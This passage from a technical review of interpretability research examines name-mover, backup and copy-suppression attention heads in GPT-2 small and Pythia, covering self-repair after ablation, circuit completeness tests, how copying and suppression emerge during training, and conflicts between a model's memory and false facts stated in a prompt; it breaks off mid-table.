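The label "backup" fits two of these heads, L9H0 and L9H7, poorly, because deleting the name movers can't change what they read or write. Both are in layer 9, alongside two of the name movers and before the third, and heads in the same layer all read the residual stream as the previous layer left it. Their measured effect may still change, because later MLPs and the final layer normalisation process their output differently. But Wang and colleagues selected heads by the size of their effect after the deletion,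 not by how much it had grown, so their list can include heads whose output didn't change.

As a group, the backup heads matter more after the name movers are deleted. On one of Erramilli's templates, removing all eight backup heads from the intact model lowered the margin by 0.35, while removing them after the name movers were gone lowered it by 1.41. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, likewise found that the backups' direct contribution roughly tripled when the name movers were removed.

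Wang and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, that dropout might explain the backup heads, since a model trained with parts of it randomly switched off benefits from having spares. Copy suppression developed without dropout in Pythia, but that doesn't show whether dropout explains the heads that take over copying.

### Three tests of the circuit

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour and still leave out parts that the model would use if others were deleted, so Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Below, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F of a set of parts is the mean margin when only those parts keep their normal output.

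A circuit C is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). Here F(C) was 0.46 lower, a 13 percent shortfall that matches the 87 percent reported earlier. The 26 heads also need the MLPs to do the task. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first lowered the margin to −1.1.

The team also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup heads. Its margin differed from the full model's by only 0.1, so by the same measure it is more faithful than the full circuit. Measuring faithfulness is therefore not enough to detect that a circuit lacks both the heads that lower Mary and the heads that replace the name movers.

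Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) that faithfulness also depends heavily on how it is measured. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. Their averages also came from only about seven examples per template. The 87 percent figure therefore depends on that procedure as much as on the circuit.

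Completeness is a harder test. Remove the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the model, and the two should still agree:

incompleteness = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

Suppose a model has two mechanisms, either of which can do the task. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if that mechanism is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model can still do the task using the other mechanism. Checking every possible set K of heads to remove would take too long, so the team tried random sets, whole groups of heads, and sets built up one head at a time to make the gap between the circuit and the model as large as possible.

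The 26-head circuit did well on the random sets and the whole groups, where the 13-head version did badly. Both failed the targeted search, which found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, nearly the whole original margin. These sets mix heads from different groups. The paper lists four of them, and three contain the name mover L9H9 and three contain L10H7. Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret the sets, so they knew that the circuit was incomplete but didn't know what was missing.

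The team also tested minimality, meaning whether each head in the circuit is needed. For each head, they looked for a set K of other heads such that, once K was removed, removing the head as well noticeably changed the margin. Every head passed, with a change of at least 1 percent of the original margin, though some barely did. L9H0 and L11H9 showed an effect only after the team removed all the name movers and negative heads, and the margin then moved from 0.45 to 0.41.

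The test counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't distinguish deletions that hurt the right answer from deletions that help it. Removing L9H9 and L10H0 from the circuit lowered the right answer's margin to 1.91, but also removing L9H6, the last name mover, raised it to 2.11.

### How much of the recovery comes from suppressing less

McDougall and colleagues set out to divide the recovery among the heads responsible. They ablated the name movers and measured each later head's direct contribution to the margin before (x_c) and after (y_c). With C as the set of later components, the share of self-repair that belongs to component c is:

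share of c = (y_c − x_c) / sum over i in C of (y_i − x_i)

As an invented example, suppose a negative head's contribution to Mary rises from −1.5 to −0.5 and a backup head's rises from 0.2 to 1.7, while nothing else changes. The gains are 1 and 1.5, so the negative head supplies 40 percent of the self-repair, even though its contribution is still negative. In GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10 together supply 39 percent of the self-repair.

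The 39 percent is a share of the later components' combined change, not the fraction of the margin that the negative heads restore. It is also unclear which deletion the number describes. The paper's text describes ablating all three name movers, but the figure's caption mentions only those in layer 9. If only those were ablated, the remaining name mover, L10H0, would itself be a later head that could contribute to the repair.

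Erramilli found a larger role for released suppression. The interaction between the name movers and the negative heads was 1.83 logits, compared with 1.08 between the name movers and the backups. These are total effects, which include the reactions of other heads, whereas McDougall and colleagues measured direct contributions and divided by the change in every later component. Negative heads account for a large part of the recovery in both studies, but the 39 percent figure depends on how the recovery is measured.

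### Less suppression and more copying

The negative and backup heads both push the margin up after the deletion, but they get there by opposite changes in attention:

- **Negative heads** attend to Mary because the name movers have copied her. When the copying stops, they attend to her less and so suppress her less.
- **Backup heads** attend to Mary less while the name movers are copying her. When the copying stops, they attend to her more and so copy her more.

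McDougall and colleagues found this contrast in the weights. They combined a name mover's OV matrix with a later head's QK matrix:

M = MLP₀(W_E)ᵀ · W_OVᵀ · W_QK · MLP₀(W_E)

This table shows how strongly a copied name, as written by the name mover, draws the later head's attention to each name in the context. The team calculated it for the 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary and checked where each name ranked when the name mover had copied it. A median rank near 1 means that the later head attends more to the copied name than to nearly all other names, as the negative heads do, and a median rank near 141 means that it attends less, as the backup heads do.

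They also tested the negative heads on actual prompts by replacing what these heads receive from the name movers with its value from a prompt with unrelated names. L10H7 then attended to Mary only 0.08 more than to the first John, and L11H10 only 0.0006 more. The name movers therefore cause nearly all of the negative heads' preference for Mary. A head that attends equally to both names lowers both by about the same amount, so it barely affects the margin between them.

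That explains how a negative head's contribution can rise to about zero, but not why Wang and colleagues saw L10H7's contribution become positive. L10H7 could be attending more to John than to Mary and lowering John's score instead, though neither team tested this. McDougall and colleagues found a related case in one of Stanford's retrained versions of GPT-2 small. One head in that model lowered the right name's score less after the deletion, but in the intact model it attended equally to Mary and to the second John, unlike the negative heads in the original GPT-2 small.

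### When one suppressor covers for another

Self-repair can work against the right answer. Deleting L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress Mary more, as it does with "love", and this keeps the margin down.

Wang and colleagues' minimality results contain a sign of this, although they didn't present it that way. Removing L11H10 from the circuit gave a margin of 3.13, removing L10H7 gave 3.27, and removing both gave 4.07. The same table puts the untouched circuit at 2.62. The separate gains are then 0.51 and 0.65, which add up to 1.16, but the joint gain is 1.45. Each head's removal matters more when the other can't cover for it. (The 87 percent figure implies a starting margin of 3.10 instead of 2.62, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Starting from 3.10 would make the gap between the separate and joint gains even wider.)

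McDougall and colleagues also tested this connection on ordinary text. They left L10H7's direct effect on the logits alone but kept its output from reaching later components. Without that input, L11H10 lowered words that L10H7 had already lowered. The loss rose about twice as much as it did with the connection between the two heads intact. The researchers were surprised that the Kullback–Leibler divergence hardly differed between the two conditions.

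### What makes the backup heads respond

The contrast in attention doesn't show what the backup heads respond to. An obvious candidate is the prediction itself. The name movers write along the unembedding direction for "Mary", and a backup head might attend less to that name when it is already predicted.

McDougall and colleagues tested this by editing the name movers' output as it reaches the later heads' queries. In one version they kept only the part along Mary's unembedding direction, and in the other they removed only that part. They held layer normalisation's scaling fixed so that it couldn't interfere, and they applied the same edit to L10H7's output because that output affects L11H10.

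Removing the "Mary" direction from the name movers' output changed most backup heads' contribution to the margin very little. If that direction stopped these heads from copying the name, removing it should have had much the same effect as deleting the name movers. Something else in the name movers' output must therefore be stopping them.

A second experiment supported the same conclusion. Strengthening the unembedding direction for "Mary" in L10H7's input makes that head attend more to "Mary". The team strengthened the same direction in the backup heads' input, using the part of L9H9's output along it, but didn't see the steady fall in attention they expected if these heads were responding to the prediction.

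The backup heads respond to the name movers, but mostly to some signal other than the prediction that the name movers write. McDougall and colleagues couldn't say what that signal represents. Ahmad and colleagues later found that seven of the ten heads they could test in the names circuit already oppose earlier components in the intact model, in proportion to the strength of those components' signal, and so questioned whether deletion switches anything on.

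## Pythia during training: copying comes before suppression

Dahiya and Blondin ran the names task on Pythia's training checkpoints to find out whether copying heads or suppressing heads formed first, which a finished model like GPT-2 small doesn't show. The Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same data in the same order. Their developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model.

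### Below chance at step 2000

An untrained model chooses between Mary and John more or less at random, so its accuracy is about 50 percent. In Pythia, accuracy first falls during training, to a lowest point that Dahiya and Blondin call the floor. The floor is 31.7 percent for the 160M model (160 million parameters) and 29.3 percent for the 410M model, both at step 2000, and 36.3 percent for the 1B model at step 1000. By the end of training, at step 143,000, accuracy is close to 100 percent.

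The model's general predictions improve over the same period, so the loss alone doesn't reveal the problem. On a fixed sample of text from Pythia's training corpus, the 160M model's loss fell from 3.73 at step 1000 to 3.14 at step 2000 and 2.68 at step 10,000.

Below-chance accuracy at this stage means only that the model gives John a higher probability than Mary on most prompts, not that it answers "John". When the 160M model's accuracy was lowest, John had a mean probability of 2.4 percent and Mary 1.2 percent, and some other token ranked first on nearly 99 percent of prompts.

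That preference also appeared in nine other 160M training runs, which varied the random seed, the order of the data or the starting weights. Accuracy at its lowest point was between 14.7 and 36.3 percent in these runs. The preference also held on other prompts. Accuracy was 34.2 percent with new names in new templates, and on 34 hand-written sentences with more varied grammar, the 160M model preferred the right name only 2.9 percent of the time.

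Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) had earlier tracked Pythia on the same task in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They reported that performance generally doesn't decline once a model begins to learn the task, which is compatible with the dip if learning begins only after the dip's lowest point. They also found that name movers and copy suppression heads both appear early, and that the name movers emerge between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Step 2000 is at about 4 billion tokens, so the dip falls within that period.

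Dahiya and Blondin traced the problem to the second "John". In layers 3 to 5 of the 160M model, they replaced the residual stream at that position with its value from a prompt that had a different name there. At step 2000, when the margin was lowest, this raised it from −0.75 to 0.20. In the finished model, the same replacement lowered the margin by 4.12. Random vectors of the same length had almost the same effects, so the effects come from disrupting the original information, not from introducing another name. The information stored at the second "John" therefore lowers Mary's margin at step 2000 but raises it by the end of training.

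### The heads that copy John

To find the heads responsible, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output in turn and kept the heads whose replacement shifted the prediction toward Mary. This left 21 of 144 heads in the 160M model, 17 of 384 in the 410M model and 22 of 128 in the 1B model. They fixed these sets before testing them on other names and templates.

The test replaced the outputs of all the selected heads at "to" with their control means. A head's control mean is its average output over many prompts where no name repeats, and these prompts shared no names or templates with the test prompts. The researchers used a mean because outputs taken from a single other prompt could carry that prompt's name, which might then compete with John. This replacement raised the margin by 0.804 at 160M, 0.285 at 410M and 0.381 at 1B.

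At 160M the gain is about as large as the full deficit of 0.75 at the floor. At 410M it is less than half the deficit, so something else must also favour John there. These comparisons are rough because the prompts differ. On another set of prompts, replacing the same 21 heads at 160M raised the margin by 1.09.

The margin could also rise because John's logit fell, even if an unrelated name overtook Mary. Dahiya and Blondin therefore also compared Mary with the higher of John and a name that wasn't in the prompt. The gains were smaller, and at 1B the uncertainty interval included zero.

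To test whether similar heads would have the same effect, the researchers built 200 comparison sets in the 160M model. Each matched the selected heads on layer, attention to the names and strength of output, among other things. None of the sets raised the margin by more than 0.06. The result was much less clear in another 160M model, which they trained separately to get more frequent checkpoints. In that model, the selected heads raised the margin by 0.319 and the best comparison set raised it by 0.316.

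These experiments show that the heads favour John, but not that they copy his name, since they might only be responding to repetition. So Dahiya and Blondin changed only what the selected heads read through their OV circuits at the first "John", using the corresponding vectors from a prompt with another name in that position. They left the second "John" unchanged. If the heads copy, their output should shift towards the substituted name, and it did. At 160M, John's logit fell by 2.03 and the substituted name's rose by 2.26. The logits moved in the same directions at the other two sizes, by about 0.75 each at 410M and 0.4 each at 1B.

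Two other explanations fit the results poorly. In all three models, two mentions of John raised the logit for John by less than the sum of their separate effects. They should have raised it by more if the model gave a name an extra boost for appearing twice. Removing a direction in the residual stream that distinguishes repeated names from new ones lowered accuracy from 31.7 percent to as low as 23 percent, whereas accuracy should have risen if that direction caused the preference for John.

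*Detection Without Suppression*, a workshop abstract with nearly identical figures for the second-mention test, also reports that the 160M model contains information about repetition during the dip. A simple classifier could read this information from the second mention with 99 percent accuracy. But the same kind of classifier reached about 89 percent on an untrained model, so most of that accuracy did not depend on the model's training.

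Later in training, replacing the same copying heads no longer consistently helps Mary, and at 160M the set eventually favours her. The heads that make up other circuits also change during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that, in models of about a billion parameters, the induction heads present when the circuit forms overlap with the final set by only about a third, so looking only at the final heads would miss many of the early ones.

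### The head that lowers John later

To look for suppression, Dahiya and Blondin started with each finished model. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its average, picked the head whose replacement lowered the margin most, and traced that head back through earlier checkpoints. In the table, projection measures how far the head's output points along John's unembedding direction. A negative value means the head pushes against predicting John.

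| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | L8H9 | L12H12 | L11H0 |
| Attention to the second John at the floor | 0.0088 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Attention at the end of training | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
| Projection at the floor | −0.034 | −0.005 | −0.025 |
| Projection at the end of training | −6.22 | −2.10 | −7.27 |
| Final margin | 3.79 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Final margin with the head replaced | 1.13 | 1.34 | 1.63 |

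In the 160M model, the change is abrupt. L8H9 puts less than 1 percent of its attention on the second John at step 2000 and 85 percent at step 3000, as accuracy begins to recover. Its projection goes from −0.034 to −1.34 over the same steps. The 410M head makes a similar jump in attention, but its projection grows more slowly. The 1B measurements cover only the point of lowest accuracy and the end of training.

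The projections overstate the heads' effect. At 1B the projection is −7.27, yet replacing the head lowers the margin by only 1.59. A projection on John's direction includes suppression that would lower Mary equally, which leaves the margin unchanged. The effect of replacing the head is a better measure of its importance, although it is probably a little inflated because the researchers chose each head for having the largest such effect.

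Even without these heads, the finished models usually give Mary the higher score, with accuracy of 78 percent at 160M, 90 percent at 410M and 99 percent at 1B. So recovery from the dip must involve more than the growth of one head.

A separate comparison supports the view that copying comes before suppression. Using the 160M model with densely saved checkpoints, Dahiya and Blondin applied the same replacement to the set of copying heads and to a set of 15 suppressing heads. The copying heads were already harmful at step 1800, the earliest checkpoint compared. The suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6000, well after that model's floor at step 2850.

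### Putting the finished head into the early model

A head that grows as accuracy recovers might not be causing the recovery. To test whether what the head learned can change the answer, Dahiya and Blondin copied its finished weights into the early floor model. They replaced the head's query, key, value and output parameters and nothing else. The floor model then ran normally, with the transplanted head computing its output from that model's own residual stream.

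The average preference changed from John to Mary at every size. The margin rose from −0.75 to 0.85 at 160M, from −0.70 to 1.88 at 410M and from −0.54 to 0.98 at 1B. To express this as a share of the whole improvement during training, they calculated:

gap closed = (margin after transplant − margin at floor) / (final margin − margin at floor)

The single head closed 35.3 percent of the gap at 160M, 67.9 percent at 410M and 40.5 percent at 1B. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together closed no more than 10.7 percent in any of the models, so the single head's effect is not mainly due to its weights being finished.

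Multiplying the early head's output by 16 at 160M didn't work either, raising the margin only to −0.54. Training must therefore change where L8H9 attends or what it writes there, not only how strongly it writes. At 410M, also transplanting eight heads that promote the right name closed 88.1 percent of the gap in total.

The transplant is the paper's strongest evidence that suppression can end the preference for John. It doesn't show that recovery required L8H9, since a model prevented from developing that head might have recovered another way.

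### Is this copy suppression?

L8H9 could be a copy suppressor that attends to John because earlier components predict that name. It could also work like GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads, which respond to the repeated name and steer the name movers' attention away from it, or it might do some of both.

L8H9's output points against John, which fits copy suppression, but its attention fits S-inhibition better. A head that attended to John only because the model was predicting that name should attend to both mentions, while L8H9 puts 93 percent of its attention on the second. A preference for recent tokens could also explain this. *Detection Without Suppression* calls the late-developing heads S-inhibition heads and reports that they eventually contribute 10.8 times as much to the margin as the name movers.

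L8H9 can't read the output of nine of the 21 copying heads at 160M, because they are in layer 8 or later. The other 12 could supply a prediction of John for it to suppress, but Dahiya and Blondin didn't remove them to see whether L8H9's attention changed. They also didn't apply McDougall and colleagues' weight tests to L8H9 or measure how much of its effect passes through the attention of later heads.

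They tested whether the suppressing heads depend on the model's first MLP by replacing its output with the output from a prompt where the second "John" was a different name. L8H9's attention to that position fell from 0.93 to 0.68, and the suppressing heads in the other two models also attended to it less. The MLP had no direct effect on the heads, so its influence must have passed through other components.

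Replacing the first MLP's output can't separate the two accounts. Pythia's attention heads and MLPs run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the token at its own position, and replacing its output changes which name later components read there. The new name isn't a repeat, so an S-inhibition head would attend to it less. The model is also less likely to be predicting the new name, so a copy suppressor would attend to it less too.

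The transplant leaves the same ambiguity. At the floor, the model both favours John and contains information that his name is repeated, so a transplanted head could use either the preference or the information about repetition.

Other work on Pythia gives mixed evidence. Tigges and colleagues report that Pythia's copy suppression heads help on the names task by lowering the prediction of John. They suggest that earlier components strongly predict both names, and the heads lower whichever name appears more often. This explanation would fit L8H9 well.

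Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They ran versions of McDougall and colleagues' two weight tests on finished Pythia models, and only one head at 410M scored at least 0.5 out of 1. To compare model sizes, they used the two best-scoring heads in each model. At 410M, these two heads together directly lowered Mary's margin by about 1.1. L10H7 also lowers it in GPT-2 small. They don't name the two heads, but if L12H12 were one of them, the other would have to outweigh its effect.

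The difference may come from how the researchers chose which heads to study. Tigges and colleagues scored heads that were already in the circuit for the task, whereas Gupta and colleagues searched the weights of all heads. Until someone runs those weight tests on L8H9, L12H12 and L11H0, it is safer to say that these heads suppress the repeated name than that they perform copy suppression.

### Other models and tasks

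The dip also occurs in larger Pythia models, though Dahiya and Blondin didn't trace individual heads in them. At step 2000, accuracy was 32.3 percent in the 6.9B model and 42 percent in the 12B model. Disrupting the second mention raised the margin for "Mary" at that step but lowered it by about 4 at the end of training.

Two of Stanford's retrained versions of GPT-2 small provide closer evidence on whether copying develops before suppression. At step 1500, both models gave John a logit more than 1.4 higher than Mary's. Replacing the first MLP's output with its output from a prompt without the repeated name raised Mary's margin over John by 1.12 in one model and 1.47 in the other. Replacing the head that would later suppress John had almost no effect. By the end of training, replacing that head lowered Mary's margin by 1.93 and 1.51. The head is L10H10 in one model and L10H7 in the other.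 Separately trained models can use the same head position for different jobs, and L10H7 in the original GPT-2 small lowers Mary's logit instead.

The early evidence is weak in OLMo-1B, an open model from a third family. Accuracy was 43.7 percent at the early checkpoint, and replacing the state at the second mention raised the margin by only 0.045. The same replacement lowered the margin by 5.14 in the finished model. This reversal does not show which OLMo heads copy or suppress.

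A related pattern appears when the model has to recall a fact despite a competing answer, on prompts that state the capitals of two places and then ask again about the first. Accuracy fell from 56.7 percent at step 512 to 8.3 percent at step 3000, then rose to 91.7 percent by the end of training. The head that lowers the competing capital in the finished model had almost no effect during the dip. Dahiya and Blondin didn't test for copying heads on this task. On subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose a verb to match an earlier noun, their intervention had a small positive effect throughout, with no reversal.

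### Why copying might come first

Dahiya and Blondin don't know why training produces copying before suppression. Suppression may have no use until some earlier pathway makes the repeated name a strong candidate, which would fit McDougall and colleagues' speculation that later heads learn to correct early copying. The order may also come from the training data.

Some small experiments suggest that the data plays a role. In one, Dahiya and Blondin trained tiny models on sequences of three symbols. In at least 90 percent of the examples, the right answer was the last symbol, but when the last symbol repeated the first, the answer was the middle one. All ten models dropped below chance on these exceptions at some point during training, so a common copying rule with rare exceptions is enough to produce a dip. Dahiya and Blondin didn't examine what happened inside the models.

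They also trained eight-layer models on Wikipedia text and replaced some of it with sentences from the names task. Without these sentences, the models never learned the task. When the sentences made up 5 or 15 percent of the sequences, accuracy on unfamiliar names dipped below chance and then recovered to about 90 percent in the main run. At 30 percent there was no such dip, so a model can learn the task without first getting worse at it, though accuracy reached only 75.7 percent.

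Two models trained on ordinary web text came to favour John, even with no names sentences added to their training data. Neither developed the strong preference for Mary that fully trained Pythia models show, so these runs reproduce the harmful phase but not the recovery.

Gupta and colleagues looked for signs that suppression develops as a correction in checkpoints from four Pythia models. They applied the logit lens after each layer and measured how far Mary's margin over John in the middle of the model exceeded its final value. Suppression broadly rose and fell with this excess during training. But they counted only heads that lower the right name, which excludes heads like L8H9, and they didn't intervene to test whether one change caused the other. The average excess also disappeared when they compared Mary with all other tokens instead of John.

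Dahiya and Blondin say that to test whether copying causes suppression to develop, researchers would need to change the data or intervene during training so that copying develops differently, then measure the effect on suppression. Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to show exactly when copying or suppression develops. The main ones come every thousand steps, and L8H9 goes from nearly inactive to strongly engaged between two of them.

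## When the copied answer may be wrong: several candidates, or a false statement in the prompt

On the names task, L10H7 lowers the logit for "Mary", but "Mary" is still the model's top answer. Suppression is more likely to change the answer when the model has copied a wrong one, or when the context contains several words it could copy. Researchers have tested both situations, mostly in small models. Suppression heads changed many answers in these tests, but usually after the researchers had chosen which word to suppress.

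### What suppression can do to a lead

Suppose a prompt mentions London and Warsaw, and the model has to answer with one of them. In this invented example, copying heads add 4 to London's logit and 2 to Warsaw's. A suppressing head then removes half of what they added, leaving 2 for London and 1 for Warsaw. London still leads, but its odds over Warsaw fall from about 7:1 to about 3:1. A head that removes the same share from both candidates cannot reverse their order unless it removes more than the copying heads added.

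The order can change if a candidate also has support that didn't come from copying. Write *c* for the copied part of a city's logit, *m* for the part from elsewhere, such as the model's memory of a fact, and *s* for the share of the copied part that the head removes:

London's margin after suppression = (1 − s) × (c_London − c_Warsaw) + (m_London − m_Warsaw)

If memory adds 1.5 to Warsaw, London starts ahead, 4 to 3.5. Removing a quarter of the copied part produces a tie at 3, and removing more puts Warsaw ahead. The table shows what happens when the head removes half.

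| Support from elsewhere | Logits before | Logits after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | London 4, Warsaw 2 | London 2, Warsaw 1 | London's lead shrinks |
| Memory adds 1.5 to Warsaw | London 4, Warsaw 3.5 | London 2, Warsaw 2.5 | Warsaw takes the lead |
| The word "the", not copied, has 2.5 | London 4, Warsaw 2, "the" 2.5 | London 2, Warsaw 1, "the" 2.5 | Neither city is the answer |

In the second row, suppression corrects a mistake if Warsaw is right, but it removes a right answer if London is right and the model's memory is out of date. In the third row, suppression also removes a right answer if London or Warsaw was correct and ranked first. London's margin over Warsaw stays positive in that row, so someone who measured only that margin would miss the change.

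Real heads don't have to suppress in proportion. The more a head attends to London, the less attention it has left for Warsaw. If the head subtracted 2.5 from London and nothing from Warsaw, Warsaw would lead 2 to 1.5 even without a contribution from memory.

### Three colours on a table

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, studies Colored Objects, a task with three candidate answers. One prompt describes a table with a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. A solved example with other objects comes first, to show that the answer should be a colour. The researchers used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did poorly on the task. On all 1,000 prompts, the model answered with one of the three colours in the new question, but it chose the right one only 49.6 percent of the time,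 compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing among the three.

The model handles the pencil question like this:

1. Duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that "pencil" has appeared before.
2. Other heads, which the researchers call content gatherers, attend from the end of the prompt to the second "pencil" and pass on which object the question is about.
3. Mover heads, the same kind of head as the name movers, attend to the colours and copy the one they attend to most.

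Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35 percent, about what guessing would give.

The names task uses much of this circuit too. The researchers took the most important 2 percent of heads for each task, which gave 32 heads, and 25 of them were important for both. Only the names task relied on L19H1, the negative head, and on three inhibition heads, which correspond to the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. Only the colours task relied on the three content gatherers. The mover heads use a repeated name to determine where not to look, and a repeated object to find the right colour. Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure overlap, but they also compared the colours circuit with the circuit for a task that has a very different solution, completing the end year of a war that began in 1732. GPT-2 medium uses 18 components for that task,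 and only four of them are also in the colours circuit.

The inhibition heads and L19H1 are still active on the colours task, but they do little to help. The inhibition heads attend to all three colours and to the answer from the solved example, without favouring the wrong colours. Replacing their output increases the right colour's margin by 1 to 3 percent.

L19H1 was the most important head for the margin on the names task, and it has a similar but much weaker role here. It still lowers the tokens it attends to, but most of its attention goes to the first token of the prompt, which researchers often take as a sign that a head is idle. The colours and the earlier answer usually get less than 5 percent of its attention, and it contributes only about 1 percent of the margin. Lowering the earlier answer may still help by making the model less likely to repeat it, but slightly lowering all three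 colours does almost nothing to separate them.

Merullo and colleagues then made the heads attend to the wrong colours. At the end of the prompt, they split each chosen head's attention equally between "black" and "yellow", and let the rest of the model run.

| Heads redirected to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| L19H1 | 78.1% |
| The three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

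The change introduced no new mistakes. L19H1 directly lowered the colours it now attended to. The inhibition heads worked mainly by steering the mover heads, as they do on the names task. On prompts the model had already answered correctly, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right colour's margin roughly tripled.

The researchers had to know the right answer to set this up, because it determined which two colours the heads would suppress. The experiment shows that the model can use a correct suppression signal, but not that it can produce one. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the inhibition heads, in layers 12 and 13, act before the content gatherers have finished passing on the object's identity. Timing can't fully explain L19H1, which comes several layers later and still attends mostly to the first token.

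Some mistakes occur because L19H15 copies "brown" too readily, sometimes even from the solved example. The copy suppressor L19H1 can't respond to this copying because it is in the same layer and doesn't receive L19H15's output.

### A false statement to copy

When a prompt contains a false statement, a model can copy the false word or recall the true one. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which a model can continue with "Google" or "Apple". They made 10,000 prompts each for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs facts with plausible false alternatives. GPT-2 small gave the false word a higher probability than the true one on 96 percent of its prompts.

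In GPT-2 small, the heads that matter most here also appear in the names circuit. The four heads that most favour the false word are the three name movers, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, and one backup name mover, L10H10. L10H7 and L11H10 most favour the true word, and together they supply almost 70 percent of all contributions in that direction. Both groups attend mainly to the false word.

L10H7 and L11H10 favour the true answer only by lowering the false word's logit, which they do more than any other heads in the model. They don't raise the true word's logit, so any gain for "Apple" depends on support from elsewhere, as Warsaw's did in the second row of the invented example.

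When Ortu and colleagues ablated the two heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.13 to 0.65 percent, so at their normal strength the heads change the outcome on only about 3.5 percent of prompts. The team then multiplied each head's attention to the false word by 5. Because they did this after softmax, attention to other words stayed the same, and each head wrote five times as much from the false word's position. This raised the share of true answers to 50 percent. In Pythia-6.9B, multiplying the attention of three other heads (L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8) raised the share from 30 to 50 percent.

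*Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* reproduced the GPT-2 result and tried more values for the two heads' attention to the false word. The table gives the number of true answers on the 10,000 prompts as that attention increases.

| Attention multiplied by | True answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

At a multiplier of 100, the model gave neither word on most prompts. The researchers also multiplied the attention of random heads in the same layers. With multipliers up to 10, the model mostly kept repeating the falsehood, so the effect depends on which heads they chose.

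### A memory head that might be a suppressor

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, 2023) earlier found a single head in Pythia-1.4B with a large effect on this kind of conflict. Each of their prompts contains a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of that country. They paired 248 countries with other countries' capitals to make 62,992 prompts.

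One head, L15H7, favoured the remembered capital, and the researchers called it a memory head. When they multiplied its value vectors by a negative number, reversing its output, the share of answers that gave the prompt's city rose from 26 to 86.2 percent, and the share that gave the remembered capital fell from 43 to 4 percent. Strengthening L15H7 had a smaller effect, raising the remembered capital's share only to about 50 percent.

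It isn't clear whether L15H7 raises "Warsaw" or lowers "London". Yu and colleagues chose the head by the difference between the two logits, which would look the same either way. They also analysed its OV matrix, found that many of the tokens it acts on are place names, and took this as a sign that the head promotes geographical words. But their method lists the tokens a head affects without showing whether the head raises or lowers them, so a head that suppressed place names could produce the same list.

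When Yu and colleagues reversed the memory head, answers that repeated the prompt's opening, "The capital of" followed by the country and "is", rose from 7,961 to 57,440. This would fit a suppressor, since reversing a head that lowers copied words should make the model copy more. Yu and colleagues suggested that weakening the memory head makes the model rely more on the prompt, but said that this needed further testing. They didn't study L10H7 or L11H10.

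They also found that models gave the remembered capital more often when the country was common in the training data, and gave the prompt's city less often when that city was common. Larger models gave the remembered capital more often. Reversing L15H7 removed the effect of frequency on the capitals task, but the same change failed on CounterFact, where models then gave both the remembered and the copied answer less often.

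### When the prompt is true

L10H7 and L11H10 suppress true words as well as false ones. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* tested this by replacing the false word in each prompt with the true one. In the iPhone prompt, for example, "Apple" would replace the name of the false developer.

Strengthening the heads made the models less accurate. When the researchers multiplied the attention by 5, GPT-2 small gave the true answer less than 90 percent of the time, and when they multiplied it by 10, less than 70 percent. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70 percent at 10, and its other answers were mostly "the" or "also". This is the case in the third row of the invented example, where suppression removes a right answer and the model gives an unrelated word instead. The heads in this test were much stronger than normal, so it doesn't show how often they make an unaltered model miss the right answer.

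The results on false prompts also depend partly on the model copying the true answer from the prompt. In 62 percent of GPT-2 small's prompts, the subject contains the true answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". When attention to the false word was multiplied by 10, the model gave the true answer on 71 percent of these prompts but on only 23 percent of the rest. So about five in six of its true answers came on prompts where it could have copied them. On prompts that didn't contain the true answer, it gave neither the true nor the false answer 45 percent of the time, so removing the false word often left it without a strong memory of another answer.

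For a prompt about the Honda Aviator, both candidates are in the context, and the researchers strengthened the heads' attention only to the wrong one. As on the colours task, they specified which candidate was wrong.

Pythia-6.9B seems to rely more on memory. Only 29 percent of its prompts contain the true answer. On the rest, strengthening the heads still raised the share of true answers from about 30 to about 40 percent.

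### The same heads on other wordings, subjects and models

Ortu and colleagues meant to include only facts that the model gets right when the prompt contains no false statement. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that GPT-2 small got only 5,179 of its 10,000 right, and Pythia-6.9B got 9,137. When Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts again and repeated the GPT-2 experiment, the main result held up.

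They also changed the word at the start of the prompt and, in another version, replaced the repeated sentence with a question such as "What company developed iPhone?" The table shows how often GPT-2 small gave the true word rather than the false one, ignoring all other answers.

| Prompt | Unaltered model | Attention of L10H7 and L11H10 to the false word multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
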